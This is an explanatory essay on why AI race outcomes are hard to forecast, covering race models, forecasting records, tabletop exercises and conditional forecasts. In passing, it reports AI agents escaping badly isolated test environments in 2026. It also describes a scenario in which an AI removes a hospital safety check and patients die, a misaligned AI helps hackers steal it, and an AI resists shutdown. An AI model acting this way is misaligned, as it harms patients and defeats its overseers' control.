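In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. An attack might start with hacking a training run and escalate to bombing data centres. The threat is plausible because a country might see a rival's superintelligence as the end of its own security. The online essay *Please don't win the AI race* compares superintelligence to a shield that could have stopped every Soviet nuclear missile, and that the Soviet Union would have had to prevent by almost any means. The main objection is that nobody can easily see when an AI project has come too close. A country might wait too long for clear proof, or act on suspicion and start a war over a project that was no threat. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a missile attack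 is much harder to mistake for ordinary research. Deterrence by sabotage would therefore need much of the same monitoring as an agreement to pause, and countries that had it could use it to support an agreement instead.

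## Why is it hard to forecast how a race will end?

The models give exact answers, such as a 75% risk of catastrophe with a race and 6% with a common rule, but a small change in one input can change the answer completely. The simplest example is Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model with two teams, no information about capabilities and μ = 1. In that case, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(2e) when enmity, e, is above a half, and zero otherwise.

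| Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Enmity is the loss from a rival's success relative to the loss from a disaster, and nobody can measure either loss because neither event has happened. A chief executive might judge a rival's victory to be half as bad as a disaster one day and three quarters as bad the next. That change in judgment is enough to turn a completely safe race into one with a one in three chance of disaster.

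The value of μ is no easier to measure. If enmity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and μ from 0.5 to 1.5, the risk could be between 0% and 75%. A forecaster can still average over the possibilities. For example, if enmities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are equally likely and μ is 1, the average risk is 28%. That average would give fair odds for a bet, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know whether a particular race is dangerous.

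Gan's model is also sensitive to assumptions that people disagree about. Commentators count either two or three leaders in the American race. In the model, two labs put 11% of their computing power into research on stronger models, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, those figures rise to 50% and 75%. The value of a head start matters about as much. Gan assumes that being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The risk would be 49% if the multiplier were 1.6 and 81% if it were 6.

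### Where the calibration fails

Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research. For some inputs, no strength of contest makes them choose 50%.

If the period Gan models would last less than about 13 months at full speed, a lab whose rivals choose 50% speed would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. Gan keeps the total risk at 75% however long the period is, so a shorter period makes each month of exposure more dangerous. With an 18-month period, a month's delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 percentage points by adding safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 points by adding exposure. With a 9-month period, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so slowing down achieves much less.

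A period that short is quite possible. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the same stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months.

The calibration also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Below that level, delay reduces the risk so little that labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, which should be riskier, but nobody can rule out a full-speed risk below 11.8%.

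Labs in the model still race in both cases. With a 9-month or 12-month period and the contest at its original strength, they put 95% of their computing power into research. But when the risk at full speed is below 11.8%, they race for a different reason, so a different policy would help. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if that risk is 75%, 35% if it is 15%, and none if it is about 11.8%. A government that tried to slow the race by making companies share their profits might therefore achieve a lot or nothing, depending on how high the risk is, which it doesn't know.

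The productivity of safety research is also unknown. If it is a quarter lower than Gan assumes, the risk is 89%, and if it is twice as high, the risk is 44%. At half the assumed level, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike, so the model gives no forecast for that case.

### The same race with different endings

Even perfect measurements would not be enough to forecast the outcome of a race that has several equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms facing a moderate danger may both race or both pace, so a forecaster who knew every number in the model would still need to know what each firm expected the other to do.

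Early moves can matter as much as expectations. Suppose two developers each copy the other's last move. If both start safe, they stay safe, and if both start unsafe, they stay unsafe. If only one starts unsafe, they swap roles every round, so half of all their moves are unsafe. The first round therefore determines how often they are unsafe, even though the rules and payoffs are the same in every case.

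A misunderstanding can have the same effect as a reckless first move. If each of two developers has a 1% chance of misreading its rival's move in any round, there is an 18% chance of at least one misreading in ten rounds. Real people are less mechanical, and Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment gave only suggestive evidence that first moves have lasting effects.

### Changes that can help or hurt

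Forecasters often know the direction of a change but not its size. For example, they may be confident that the number of developers will grow. In these models, knowing that may not be enough to predict whether the risk will rise or fall.

| Change | Lowers the risk when | Raises the risk when |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals | Teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking | Teams know each other's capability |
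| More information about rivals | Luck plays a large part, or rivals can respond to each other repeatedly | A small lead decides the race, and each team chooses its safety level only once |
| More resources for each developer | There are few developers | There are many developers |
| A delay for everyone | Safety knowledge grows quickly and models are still fairly weak | Safety knowledge grows slowly, or very dangerous models stay in use |

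When one lab holds back, the others may slow down or speed up, depending also on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Gan finds that in a nearly level race between N labs, the others slow down a little if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab gets anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. The multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. If the prize is worth five times what each surviving lab gets anyway, restraint by one of three labs would slow the other two, but if a fourth lab joined the race, the same restraint could make them speed up.

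Observers cannot always judge the danger of a race by how hard each lab competes. If every additional lab brings its own danger, each lab may put less into research as the number of labs grows. The total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

### No past races to learn from

Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. No race to build the most capable AI has ended yet, and no AI has caused a catastrophe. The nearest precedents are a few races between states, such as those for the atomic bomb and long-range missiles.

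Even if these were good comparisons, five safe races would be too few to rule out a high risk of catastrophe. If each race had a 45% risk, there would still be a 5% chance that all five ended safely. The sample is also biased, because if an earlier race had wiped out humanity, nobody would be alive to count it.

The outcome of one AI race is weak evidence of who forecast it well. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another at 25%, and no catastrophe happens. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 75%, so someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now be only about 55% confident that the first was right.

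Smaller accidents are more common and will gradually provide a record. The break-ins of 2026 already show that AI agents can escape a badly isolated test environment. But that evidence covers only one year's models and safeguards, and both are changing quickly.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Developers read forecasts and may act on them. In one version of the stag hunt described earlier, a developer should invest in safety only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a trusted forecaster puts that chance at 40%, both developers will cut safety, but if the forecaster puts it at 60%, both will invest in it. Either forecast would seem to have been right about which outcome was more likely, even though the developers and payoffs were the same in both cases.

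A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast and dangerous race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, note that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction. If governments followed it and no disaster came, critics could conclude that the original warning had been wrong, and nobody could rerun the race without the warning to check.

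### How good have AI forecasts been?

The best recent evidence on AI forecasts covers predictions of what AI can do, and most of the errors were underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

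| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
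| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were more optimistic about AI than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He thinks his main mistake was to expect a rate of progress between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

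Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, but the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. People can apparently predict AI progress fairly well over short periods, but when they missed by a lot, they again underestimated it.

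Forecasters are also too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He found similar overconfidence on every question.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that neither forecasts AI progress as well. Earlier this summer, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, during 2026.

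Errors in forecasting AI capabilities matter in a race because faster progress than expected leaves less time for safety research and legislation. But even an accurate forecast of capabilities would not show whether companies will keep their safety rules or whether governments will limit the pace of development. There are hardly any past forecasts of those decisions to check for accuracy.

One new forecast does address a slowdown. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports the views of a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, is the milestone at which Gan's race ends. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay it by at least a year, and also considered delays of one month, six months and two years. When Oscar added the forecast to the AI Futures Project's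 no-pacing timelines, the median date for TED-AI moved seven to nine months later.

That calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far away, which is doubtful. If TED-AI is only a year away, a new law may come too late to delay it by another year. If it is ten years away, governments have many more chances to act. Oscar also advises against fully deferring to the panel, though generalist forecasters are usually good at near-term questions.

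### Games and scenarios

Role-playing exercises let people act out a race that has not happened yet. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, participants play states such as the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 43 games over four years, its facilitators found that races were destabilising, that players often made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

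The games are useful for finding moves and problems that a model leaves out, but they can't show how likely a particular ending is. The facilitators help decide what follows from each move, so their own beliefs affect the results. All 43 games also used the same basic design, which makes them much weaker evidence than 43 independent races would be. The players also lose nothing real if their world is destroyed.

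Other exercises are mainly about how governments would respond to a crisis. RAND reports on four runs of an exercise in its Day After AGI series, in which participants play senior US security officials advising the president. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. These sessions were meant to help officials engage with the risks. Neither design includes companies deciding how fast to develop AI.

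Written scenarios have a similar limitation. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with three close American rivals, one company's AI removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9% but keeps racing because the market leader is pulling ahead. Later, the leader's misaligned AI lets Chinese hackers steal it, and the United States falls behind China after shutting down its own copy.

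Even when each step in a story about how a race will end is plausible, the whole story is much less likely than any one step. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

The comparison with *AI 2027* can't isolate the effect of closer competition either. The new scenario also has an AI that resists being shut down, slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent government. Any of these could explain why events turn out differently.

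Readers can also mistake a scenario for a central forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that their story has AGI arriving in roughly the single most likely year, while the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Even so, Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the story. This accuracy is evidence about the pace of progress so far, not about how the race will end.

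Scenarios are more useful for testing plans than for estimating probabilities. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a future with substantial economic growth and widespread job losses, in which a race makes safety a lower priority. Officials can ask whether a policy would still work in that future without knowing how likely it is.

### What can be forecast

Conditional forecasts are easier to defend than a single probability of disaster. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 75% at full speed and 47% if all three labs take a year longer. The Swift Centre puts the chance of such a delay at 19%, which makes the overall risk about 70%. That figure is rough, but anyone who disagrees with it can identify which of the three numbers they think is wrong and see how much changing it affects the result.

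The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked experts, superforecasters and the public about dangers such as an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model. For many questions, respondents had to consider specific scenarios of AI progress.

Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition has causes of its own. Alexander's example is an election that one party wins because the economy is already bad, so that a bad economy follows its victory without being its fault. Pacing could have the same problem, because developers are more likely to slow down when a technology looks dangerous. Suppose that half of all races involve a very dangerous technology and half involve a milder one, with these invented figures:

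| Technology | Chance that developers pace | Risk if they race | Risk if they pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Milder | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Pacing lowers the risk of catastrophe for both technologies. But across both technologies, 36% of races with pacing end in catastrophe, compared with 19% of races without it, because most races with pacing involve the more dangerous technology. A forecaster who reported only these overall rates would make pacing look harmful.

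Forecasters can also watch for signs that a race is becoming more or less dangerous:

- If the gap between the leading developers' unreleased models shrinks, each has more reason to cut safety in a race that a small lead can decide.
- If a developer relaxes a safety rule soon after a rival's release, without any new evidence about the danger, competition is probably driving the change.
- If a developer delays a model because its own policy requires it, as OpenAI did with Astra, and its rivals don't use the delay to speed up, joint pacing becomes more plausible.
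- If outside evaluators can quickly confirm to one company that another is keeping to an agreed pace, cheating becomes less attractive.

A sign is informative only if it is more common in one kind of race than in another. Suppose developers relax a rule after a rival's release in 60% of races that are becoming more dangerous and in 20% of the rest. A forecaster who sees a developer do this should raise their probability that the race is becoming more dangerous from 50% to 75%. Shorter safety testing is a weaker sign because automation can also shorten tests.

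Several of these signs are hard for outsiders to see, so a government that wants better forecasts could start by requiring developers to tell an evaluator, in confidence, what their unreleased models can do.
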